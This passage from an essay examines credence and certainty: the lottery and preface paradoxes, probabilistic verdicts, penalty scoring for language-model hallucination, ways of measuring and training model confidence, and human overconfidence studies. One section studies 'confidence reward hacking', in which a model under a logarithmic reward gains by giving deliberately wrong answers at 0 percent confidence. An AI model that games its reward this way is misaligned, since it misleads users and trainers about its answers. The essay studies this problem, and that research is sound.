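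But she has only stopped checking for now. If the ticket cost $200,000, the same 0.3 percent doubt would make a check worth $600. To someone with a credence of 1, a check is worth nothing, whatever the ticket costs. That is a serious fault in someone like Fred, who is certain about vaccines and so has no such reason to look at evidence. It seems better to keep questions open in principle and stop when further checking isn't worth it.

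Working out the value of a check also takes time. A traveler who did this for everything she believes, including the date, the station and the year printed on her passport, would miss the train. She has to leave most of her beliefs unchecked without first calculating whether she may, and certainty, or a habit of treating things as certain, lets her do that.

### Why no threshold is high enough

If people need some claims they can take as true, they could choose a threshold of confidence and believe every claim above it. The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the best-known problem for this approach, the lottery paradox, in 1961.

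Suppose a person believes whatever she gives a credence above 0.99. She knows that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so she believes it will lose, and she believes the same of every other ticket. If she may combine her beliefs, she should also believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose, even though she is certain that one will win.

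Any threshold below 1, however high, fails in a large enough lottery. In a lottery with N tickets, the chance that any given ticket loses is 1 − 1/N, which is above the threshold t whenever N is greater than 1/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.999999, for example, fails with two million tickets.

At a threshold of 1, the problem disappears for any finite lottery. If several claims each have a probability of 1, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their individual chances of being false, which is zero. The person would not believe that any particular ticket will lose. With infinitely many possibilities, even a credence of 1 doesn't prevent the problem. For each point on a fair spinner's dial, she would be certain that the spinner won't stop there, though it will stop somewhere.

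The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, involves beliefs that come from research rather than from odds. Suppose a historian makes 300 independent claims in a book and is 99 percent confident of each. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, so she sensibly writes in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. If she believes whatever is more than 95 percent likely, she believes every claim in the book and also that at least one of them is false.

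Neither paradox arises for someone who reports only numbers. She can say that each lottery ticket has a 99.9 percent chance of losing and that there is no chance they all lose. The historian can be 99 percent confident in each claim and 4.9 percent confident that the whole book is true. She can also use the numbers to work out how far it is safe to combine claims. If each of n premises has a chance of at most e of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most ne, whether or not they are independent. A conclusion that follows from three premises, each 99.9 percent likely, is therefore at least 99.7 percent likely.

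When people turn probabilities into beliefs using a threshold below 1, they can't combine those beliefs freely, the way they combine the steps of a proof. I think this is a real loss, because people usually want a premise so that they can stop keeping track of the risk that it is false.

### Credence 1 within a context

Roger Clarke and Daniel Greco, among others, accept that belief requires a credence of 1 but deny that this makes belief rare. On views like theirs, a person's credences depend on which possibilities she takes seriously at the time. While the historian is writing chapter 4, she takes the date of a treaty for granted and gives it a credence of 1. When she writes the preface, she considers the possibility that she has copied a date wrongly, and her credence falls to 0.99.

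This handles both paradoxes. A person who is thinking about the lottery takes every ticket's chance of winning seriously, so she doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose. The historian doesn't believe all her claims in the same context in which she believes that one of them is false. Within any one context, a person can combine her beliefs freely, because if each claim in a finite set has a credence of 1, their joint credence is also 1.

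The drawback of this view is that beliefs come and go with a person's attention. If a friend offers the historian a bet on the date of the treaty at terrible odds, she will probably start considering that she might be mistaken, and on this view she then stops believing the date. It is also hard to say what she believed overnight, when she wasn't considering anything.

Beddor objects that people don't ordinarily use "believe" for such a strong state. For example, a newspaper reported in 1996 that a politician's press secretary believed, but wasn't certain, that a group of legislators would accept a bill. Greco answers this kind of objection by saying that only a credence of 1 explains the role of belief in reasoning and assertion, whatever people say about belief. Beddor agrees that this role requires a strong state but thinks English already has a name for it, "certainty". Belief can then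 be weaker, so someone can believe that her flight leaves from Terminal A and still check.

This dispute is partly about words. Both sides think people reason by temporarily treating some claims as having no chance of being false. A defender of graded confidence can accept this as long as the person can recover her doubts when they matter, as the historian does when she writes in her preface that her book "probably contains a mistake."

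### Verdicts

A court has to convict or acquit, and a 99 percent probability of guilt is not itself a verdict. The court could still use a probability threshold to decide. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, convicting has the lower expected harm when 10(1 − p) is less than p, where p is the probability of guilt. The threshold is therefore 10/11, or about 91 percent.

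Smith's *Between Probability and Certainty* adapts an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen to show that a high probability of guilt may not be enough to find someone guilty. A hundred people attend a concert, but the organizers sold only one ticket, so 99 of them are gatecrashers. All anyone knows about Joe is that he was there. It is 99 percent likely that he gatecrashed, yet most people wouldn't punish him for it, and courts in many places wouldn't find against him. A court might well find against him if a witness testified that she saw him climb the fence, even though witnesses lie and make mistakes, and her testimony might make his guilt less than 99 percent likely.

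Smith concludes that high probability isn't enough to justify a belief. He proposes that evidence justifies a belief when something abnormal would have to happen for the belief to be false despite that evidence. If Joe is innocent despite the testimony, the witness must have lied or misperceived something, but if he is innocent despite the statistics, nothing abnormal has happened, because somebody had to have the ticket. Likewise, it would be as normal for one lottery ticket to win as for any other.

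Smith also thinks that a claim may not need high probability to be justified. If a claim is justified when it is true in all the normal circumstances that fit the evidence, then claims that are each justified are also justified together. Suppose each of the historian's 300 claims could be false only if something abnormal had happened, such as the forgery of a document. Then all 300 are true in every normal circumstance, so she is justified in believing that the whole book is correct, even though the probability that it is correct is only 4.9 percent.

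This keeps the freedom to combine beliefs, but it means the historian would be justified in believing that her book has no mistakes even though she would be foolish to bet on it at even odds. Smith acknowledges that every treatment of these paradoxes gives up something. He also admits that he may not have an adequate answer to what justification short of certainty could be, if not high probability.

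A defender of graded confidence can explain some of the reluctance about Joe without Smith's theory. If courts convicted on the attendance figures alone, they would convict all 100 people, including the one who had paid. The evidence against a person would be the same whether or not she bought a ticket, so the threat of punishment would give her no reason to buy one. Testimony about who climbed the fence does distinguish people who pay from people who don't. This explains why courts shouldn't punish Joe, but not why it also seems wrong to tell his family flatly that he gatecrashed. Smith's distinction between unlikely and abnormal errors is more helpful there than any number.

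### Turning a number into an answer

The best argument for graded confidence is that a decision rule can turn a number into an answer without any claim to certainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose such a rule for tests of language models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

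They suggest stating a threshold t in the instructions. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance that an answer is right is p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. It is therefore above zero exactly when p is above t, so a model should answer if its confidence is above t and abstain otherwise. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with a 95 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, while one with an 85 percent chance has 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5. Hugo's shock worked the same way, with t = 0.99.

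Calibration alone isn't enough to do well under this rule. Ruth and Omar were both perfectly calibrated on their 100-question quiz. Ruth was 70 percent confident in every answer, while Omar was 90 percent confident in 60 answers and 40 percent confident in the rest. If they answer only when doing so raises their expected score, their total scores are as follows.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Ruth | Omar |
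|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 48 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

At t = 0.75, Ruth has to abstain from everything, while Omar can answer the 60 questions he is surer of and get 54 right and 6 wrong. At t = 0.9, his confidence in those 60 answers equals the threshold, so he expects to gain nothing from giving them. A test with only one threshold shows whether a person's confidence is above or below it, which is less information about how confident she is than a proper score provides.

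*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested the rule on four leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The models were given 4,326 short factual questions, each with the rule stated. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

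The same work shows how much the scoring rule matters. When no rule was stated, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent of the questions right and 76.8 percent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong and abstained from the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When both models were told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed nearly every time and came out slightly ahead on accuracy too.

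Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, which would discourage a developer who cared only about accuracy. But with a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

Some evaluators now penalize wrong answers, usually with a fixed threshold. Anthropic has reported a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which amounts to t = 0.5. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis also weights right and wrong answers equally in its test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, reported a best score of 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, with only three models above zero. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores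 46. The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because the company removed questions that had become too easy.

A threshold of 0.5 may still be too low for many users. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68 percent of the questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so it gets about 22 percent wrong. With a penalty of 9 per wrong answer, its score would be 68 − 198 = −130. Gemini 4 Carbon gets only about 5 percent wrong and would stay above zero. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model that knew about the larger penalty might abstain more often, but someone who needs 90 percent reliability would want to know about this difference.

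The rule determines when to give a flat answer, but not what the threshold t should be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that a mistake about an elevator's weight limit is worse than one about an acronym. The rule also doesn't make the answers safe to combine. A user who wants a 90 percent chance that ten independent answers are all right should set the threshold near 0.99.

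### What developers ask of their models

Developers' written standards also leave the threshold open. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. This is weaker than Beddor's or Williamson's requirement, since people can believe things they neither know nor are certain of. But Anthropic also asks Claude to be "calibrated", which includes admitting uncertainty when relevant and not conveying more or less confidence than it has. Stating a weakly held belief without qualification would break this second requirement even if it met the first.

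Anthropic also says that giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people is "epistemic cowardice" and violates honesty. A model that answered every question with "I can't be certain" would therefore fail this standard, even though its answer would nearly always be true.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's errors. Kalai and colleagues report that the December 2025 version ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and they call this ranking vague. Under the scoring rule, every confidence threshold between 0 and 1 produces the same order, so a model that answers at 51 percent confidence and one that answers only at 99 percent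 or above both fit the ranking.

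## What does a language model report when it states its confidence?

A language model can follow an instruction such as "answer only if you are more than 90 percent confident" only if it has some level of confidence to compare with the threshold. Researchers can get a number from a model in several ways, which often give different numbers for the same answer. It is also unclear whether any of these numbers measures a credence or only estimates how often the model is right.

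### Four measures of one answer

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the confidence it states, such as the "75%" in Keeling and Street's example about whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A researcher can instead ask "Who directed Fight Club?" many times and count how often each answer appears, since the answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. If 95 of 100 answers are Fincher, she infers a confidence of about 95 percent in that answer. If 40 are Fincher, 35 are Sofia Coppola and 25 are Quentin Tarantino, she infers about 40 percent for Fincher.

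She can also read the model's token probabilities, which show how likely it is to produce each possible next word or word fragment. She enters "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and looks up the probability of "True". If it is 0.75, she takes the model to be 75 percent confident.

Or she can look at the model's internal activity with a probe, a small separate network. She trains the probe to predict from that activity whether a statement is true, using statements she already knows to be true or false. Then she applies it to "Fincher directed Fight Club". Keeling and Street cite work in which such probes did better than chance.

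*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these measures on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, after training that rewarded it only for right answers. The trained model answered 63 percent of a set of factual questions correctly. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, with answers sorted into ten bins by confidence. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

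| Measure | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The stated confidence was almost useless. A model that is right 63 percent of the time would get an error of 0.37 by saying "100%" every time. The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated confidence did, but were just as inflated. Damani and colleagues attribute this inflation to the model settling on an answer while it reasons, before it writes the final version. The probe's numbers were about right on average but identified wrong answers poorly.

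### Softmax and temperature

Before a model produces a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are known as logits and can be any positive or negative numbers. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / (e^(x_1/T) + e^(x_2/T) + ... + e^(x_N/T)),

where x_k is the logit of token k, N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the user can choose. Suppose that after "Who directed Fight Club?" the tokens "David", "Sofia" and "Quentin" have logits of 4, 2 and 1, and that all the others are low enough to ignore.

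| Temperature | David | Sofia | Quentin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

The logits are the same in every row, but a researcher who asked the question many times would infer a confidence of 98, 84 or 63 percent, depending on the temperature she chose. For an answer of several tokens, she would multiply the probabilities of the tokens. If "David" has a probability of 0.844 at a temperature of 1, and "Fincher" has a probability of 0.98 after "David", the full name has a probability of 0.844 × 0.98, or about 0.83.

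No token can have a probability of exactly 0 or 1 under this formula. Raising e to any power gives a positive number, so every token gets some share of the total and none can get all of it. Lowering the temperature brings "David" closer to 1 without reaching it. (Some programs accept a temperature of 0, but they then skip the formula, which would divide by zero, and simply choose the likeliest token.)

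The model can still write "100%", because "100" is a token like any other. Suppose a user asks how confident it is about Fincher, and it gives "100" a probability of 0.6 and "90" a probability of 0.4. It will then state complete certainty in six conversations out of ten, although it has given no token a probability of 1. The 0.6 is the probability that the model writes "100", and it doesn't directly measure anything about Fincher.

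### Does the model have a credence to report?

Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute degrees of confidence, or credences, to language models generally mean it literally. They think models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that even if models do have credences, current measures may not track them.

The claim about meaning rules out two easy ways of avoiding the problem. First, "the model is 75 percent confident that Fincher directed the film" is not shorthand for a statement about token probabilities. Those concern which word comes next, while scientists attribute confidence in claims about films, medicine and arithmetic. Second, Keeling and Street reject the suggestion that scientists only want a well-calibrated number, whatever lies behind it, because many scientists say they want honest models, ones that accurately report their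 own confidence. These scientists also warn that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, and the warning would make no sense if calibration were all they wanted.

Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a real state that helps to explain what the model does, as a person's confidence in her brakes helps to explain her driving. A computer could have such a state if a credence is defined by the role it plays rather than what it is made of. Keeling and Street don't accept a model's own reports as evidence, because models learn to imitate human writing, and people often write about how confident they are. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) later critically examined arguments that try to debunk the idea that language models have minds. They distinguish "inflationists", who think at least some attributions of mental states to models are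 warranted, from the more skeptical "deflationists".

A better argument for credences is that they may best explain what models can do. For example, a model can move around a simulated building by typing "move left" and "move right", and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about the building would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. The success of probes shows that a model's activity contains information about which statements are true. Keeling and Street point out that even if this information belonged to an attitude of some kind, the attitude might not be a credence. A probe could also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements. And a belief-like state might only sort claims into true and false, without degrees of confidence.

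### What could make the measures miss

Keeling and Street object that a model's stated confidence is sampled at random, so even a model with a credence of 0.8 would write "80%" only by chance. They allow that the average of many reports might be more informative, and Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. They replaced each sampled number with an average weighted by the model's own probabilities for the digits. For a model trained on mathematics with a reward only for right answers, this raised the ranking score from 0.78 to 0.86 but barely changed the calibration error, which went from 0.199 to 0.192. Random sampling therefore loses some of the information the model could report, but it doesn't explain why the reports are too high.

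A noisy report can still be a measurement if some mechanism connects it to the state it is meant to measure. Keeling and Street complained in 2024 that nobody had identified such a mechanism. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues looked for one, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, and had it rate its confidence without writing out any reasoning. Then they altered its internal activity at particular points in the text.

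Kumaran and colleagues pushed the model's activity at the line break just after the answer in a direction associated with high confidence, and the model then stated a higher confidence. Pushing it the other way lowered the stated confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon where the model was about to state its confidence. Pushing the activity at the token right after the line break had no effect.

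In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues took the model's activity at the line break from a low-confidence question and inserted it into a high-confidence one. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Swapping activity between two high-confidence questions didn't have this effect. They conclude that the model assesses its answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. The stored state also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities didn't.

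This is a substantial part of the mechanism Keeling and Street were missing, but it may not be all of it. When Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer and then restored only the activity at the line break, they recovered only some of the original confidence. The experiments also don't show whether the stored state is a credence or a representation of how confident a human writer would sound after giving that answer. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether the state affects anything besides the rating.

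A problem with counting repeated answers is that the user's settings, such as temperature, affect the count. Another setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough for their combined probability to reach p. With p at 0.8 and a temperature of 1, only "David" would remain in the example above, and all 100 answers would begin with it. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and a p of 1, which excludes no tokens. This removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that the resulting frequencies reflect a credence. A model that has learned a popular misconception could repeat it 100 times simply because the phrase is common.

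It is hard to derive a model's credence in a claim from the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, other affirmative words such as "sure" 0.10, "No" and its equivalents 0.10, "probably" 0.12, "unsure" 0.05 and irrelevant words such as "triangle" 0.03. If only "Yes" counts, the model is 60 percent confident. Including its synonyms raises the figure to 70 percent. If the researcher leaves out everything except affirmations and denials, it becomes 0.70/0.80, or 87.5 percent. It seems right to leave out "triangle", but "probably" expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12 percent chance of saying "probably" with a 70 percent chance of saying yes. The numbers can also change if the researcher rewords the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?"

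In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these complications by using tasks with two fixed answers, such as saying which of two patches in a picture has the higher contrast. They measured the difference between the logits of the two answers. With only two options and a temperature of 1, this difference determines the probability of each answer. For example, a difference of 2 gives the preferred answer a probability of about 88 percent.

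Kumaran and colleagues borrowed their main test from research on animals. If confidence reflects noisy evidence about the picture, it should rise on right answers as the pictures get easier, and fall on wrong ones. On an easy picture the evidence is usually strong and points the right way, so a mistake tends to happen only when noise pushes the evidence just past the midpoint to the wrong side. The logit differences showed this pattern. In the contrast task with Qwen 2.5 7B, they rose steeply on right answers as the pictures got easier (a slope of 8.08) and fell on wrong ones (a slope of −1.11). A signal can predict correctness without having this pattern, so the result suggests that the logits carry graded evidence about the picture. In complex visual reasoning, the difference still predicted which answers were right, but the full pattern disappeared. The results give Kumaran and colleagues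 a good reply to Keeling and Street for simple judgments, but not yet for questions about film directors.

### Do the numbers behave like credences?

Another approach tests whether a model's numbers fit together as credences should. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence function (its credence in each possible answer) from the estimators researchers use to approximate it, then tests whether the observed numbers are consistent with any coherent confidence function. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Freedman and Toni found in 2025 that models can't report credences that satisfy basic axioms of probability. The same paper describes Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that an attribution of belief should meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, instead of depending on a single report.

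Credences should also respond to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, on questions accompanied by helpful, irrelevant or misleading passages. On science questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence rose from 85 percent with no passage to 94 percent with a helpful one, as it should. With an irrelevant passage it fell to 71 percent, although irrelevant evidence shouldn't change a credence. But the model's accuracy also fell, from 67 to 53 percent. The drop in confidence was therefore a mistake if the number was a credence about science, but fairly sensible if it was a prediction of whether the model's own answer would be right.

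Misleading passages had a worse effect in arithmetic. GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74 to 93 percent while its accuracy fell from about 8 to 2 percent. A person who trusts a bad explanation will also become more confident in the wrong answer, so this pattern isn't incoherent. In the same test, GPT-4o's confidence fell from 92 to 88 percent, but the model was right only 17 percent of the time.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states a further difficulty in its title. If a model's stated confidence mostly follows how committed it is to its answer, the number may report something like conviction fairly well but be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Making the number a better guide to correctness might then make it a less accurate report of that conviction.

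### Rewarding a model for its confidence

Developers can train a model to state better numbers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program rewards the good ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states, so sounding sure costs it nothing. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from this reward. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the new reward is

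a − (q − a)².

A right answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is smallest when the model states a confidence of q = p, where the penalty is p(1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

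Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score can make a deliberate mistake more rewarding than an honest answer. An honest report on an answer with an even chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 percent gets 0. With these weights, a deliberate mistake has the higher expected reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can happen on practical datasets. It also proves that the Brier term avoids this problem only if its weight is at most 1. With a weight of 2, for example, an honest answer with a 30 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 ×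 0.21 = −0.12, which is again lower than the reward for a deliberate mistake.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the information it needed. The model wrote its reasoning and its answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally a number for its confidence. They also tested it on six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

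| Training | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: right answers | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on mathematics had a similar result, with the error falling from 0.26 to 0.10. The written analysis of uncertainty helped, but less than the reward did. Without the analysis, the model trained with the Brier term still had an error of only 0.09, while adding an analysis to the model trained without the term lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

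Most of the improvement came from no longer reporting near certainty. The trained model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21. A model that was right 62.1 percent of the time and always reported 62.1 percent confidence would score 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.24. The trained model therefore scored only a little better than one that, like Ruth on her quiz, was perfectly calibrated but gave no indication of which answers were right.

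The model's stated confidence levels also still didn't always form a coherent set of credences. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's stated confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one could be right, the total should be at most 1. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1, but on unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger drop in accuracy when they applied the method to other models. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model got 59.5 percent of mathematics problems right after ordinary training and 52.1 percent after training with the Brier term. On unfamiliar tasks its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.28, which is still large. Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning, and penalizes high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This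 raised accuracy to 56.7 percent, recovering more than half of the loss, and lowered the error on unfamiliar tasks to 0.19.

### Several answers, and numbers that bunch together

A single answer with a single number leaves out what the model considers the alternatives to be. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to list several answers with a confidence for each, and averaged the squared errors of all the confidences. In one example, the model reads about an underweight patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, and answers tuberculosis at 40 percent, pneumonia at 30 and bronchitis at 30. This list looks much more like a set of credences than "tuberculosis, 40 percent" does.

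On a dataset of medical diagnoses, lists of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one at a time. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right less often, 43 percent of the time compared with 55 percent. Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for whole lists. When a question has only one right answer, a separate part of the reward requires the stated confidences to add up to no more than 1. Totals within this limit are useful to a doctor, but they are weak evidence of coherent credences, because the model was trained to stay within it.

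Models also use very few of the available numbers when they state their confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three models, before any confidence training, each stated a confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Training one of them with the Brier term reduced its calibration error but didn't improve its ranking score. The trained model had mostly shifted its responses among the few numbers it used most, until its average confidence about matched its accuracy. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

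This is because reinforcement learning can reward only the responses the model produces. Training pushes the model toward a number in proportion to how often the model already states it. If the model says "30%" once in 1,000 responses, training will strengthen that response very slowly, even when 30% is exactly right.

Wang and colleagues therefore first teach the model to use the whole scale. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for each right response and 0.3 for each wrong one, so the targets average 0.6, the share that were right. The model then learns from equal numbers of examples for each target value. This improved calibration and ranking with all five reinforcement learning methods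 they tried.

Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens for expressing confidence, one for high and one for low, instead of having the model write a number. They stop the model at a fixed place after its answer and divide the probability of the "high" token by the total probability of the two to get its confidence. The softmax formula allows almost any value between 0 and 1, but never exactly 0 or 1. Because this value is computed rather than sampled, training can adjust it directly instead of waiting for the model to sample a better number.

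This made the confidence more useful for choosing which answers to keep. In mathematics, the reserved tokens offered 372 usable cutoffs, compared with 15 for the written numbers of a model trained by Damani and colleagues' method. Among the half of the answers with the highest confidence, 98.6 percent were right with the reserved tokens and 95.2 percent with the written numbers. When Fan and colleagues trained on code and tested on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.117, compared with 0.170 for Damani and colleagues' method.

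### Calibration without conviction

The reserved tokens mean nothing before training. Training adjusts their relative probability until it is a good estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. This process does not require the model to have a conviction that this probability expresses.

The same is true of a number the model writes out. In the HotpotQA experiment, a model could do fairly well by detecting whether the relevant paragraphs were missing and outputting how often it is right in such cases. An insurer sets a driver's premium in much the same way, from the accident rate of similar drivers, without any personal opinion of her. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) describes a small network that writes no text. It takes a letter from a court and returns a probability for each office that might have to deal with it. Its developers want these probabilities to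 be calibrated, but few people would ask how sure the network feels.

Imitating a calibrated person makes a model calibrated only in limited cases. Suppose a film critic is right 90 percent of the time when she says "90 percent". A model that copies both her answers and her numbers will be calibrated without having any confidence of its own. But if it copies only her way of talking and is right 60 percent of the time when it says "90 percent", it will be badly overconfident. To stay calibrated on questions she never answered, the model needs numbers that follow its own successes and failures. Training with the Brier term rewards this, so the numbers are in one sense about the model, because they estimate its chance of being right. But even excellent estimates might not describe any attitude the model has toward Fincher.

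This matters for honesty. Keeling and Street quote researchers who want a model to give accurate information and also to be honest "about itself and its internal state". Suppose a model's internal state amounts to 95 percent confidence, but training has taught it to say "70%" because such answers are right 70 percent of the time. The number is accurate about the answer but misreports the state. Training might instead have changed the state itself, and then the report would also be true. Calibration scores can't distinguish these cases, but experiments like the swaps at the line break might, if researchers ran them on the same model before and after training. Anthropic's requirement that Claude convey no more confidence than it has also assumes that Claude has such a state.

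Someone deciding whether to trust the model about *Fight Club* may not care about this difference, because 70 percent is the better number for her either way. She should care somewhat more about what the number depends on. If it depends on recognizing familiar kinds of questions, it may be unreliable on unfamiliar ones. In Damani and colleagues' tests, the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 when the questions changed.

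## How does a model's confidence differ from a person's certainty?

People also misjudge their chances on unfamiliar questions, and they are often completely certain of things that are false. Psychologists measured how often this happens long before language models existed. Their results help us compare models with real people rather than with an imaginary person who is certain only when she knows.

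### How often are people wrong when they are certain?

In 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people hundreds of general knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. After each answer, people gave the probability that it was right, from 0.50 for a pure guess to 1.00. Plous reports in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that when people were absolutely sure of an answer, they were right only about 70 to 85 percent of the time.

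People may say "100 percent" when they mean only that they are very confident. In a second experiment, subjects said which of two causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning, was more common in the United States, then stated their confidence as odds instead. Odds have no upper limit, so someone who chose 10,000 to 1 could have chosen 100 to 1 or 1,000 to 1.

| Odds stated | As a percentage | Answers that were right |
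|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75% | roughly 75% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.99% to 99.9999% | 85 to 90% |

People who gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right were correct no more often than people who gave odds of 3 to 1. Those who gave the most extreme odds were correct more often, but they should have given odds between 6 to 1 and 9 to 1. In a repeat of the experiment, subjects first heard a 20-minute lecture on odds but still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 when 5 to 1 would have been right.

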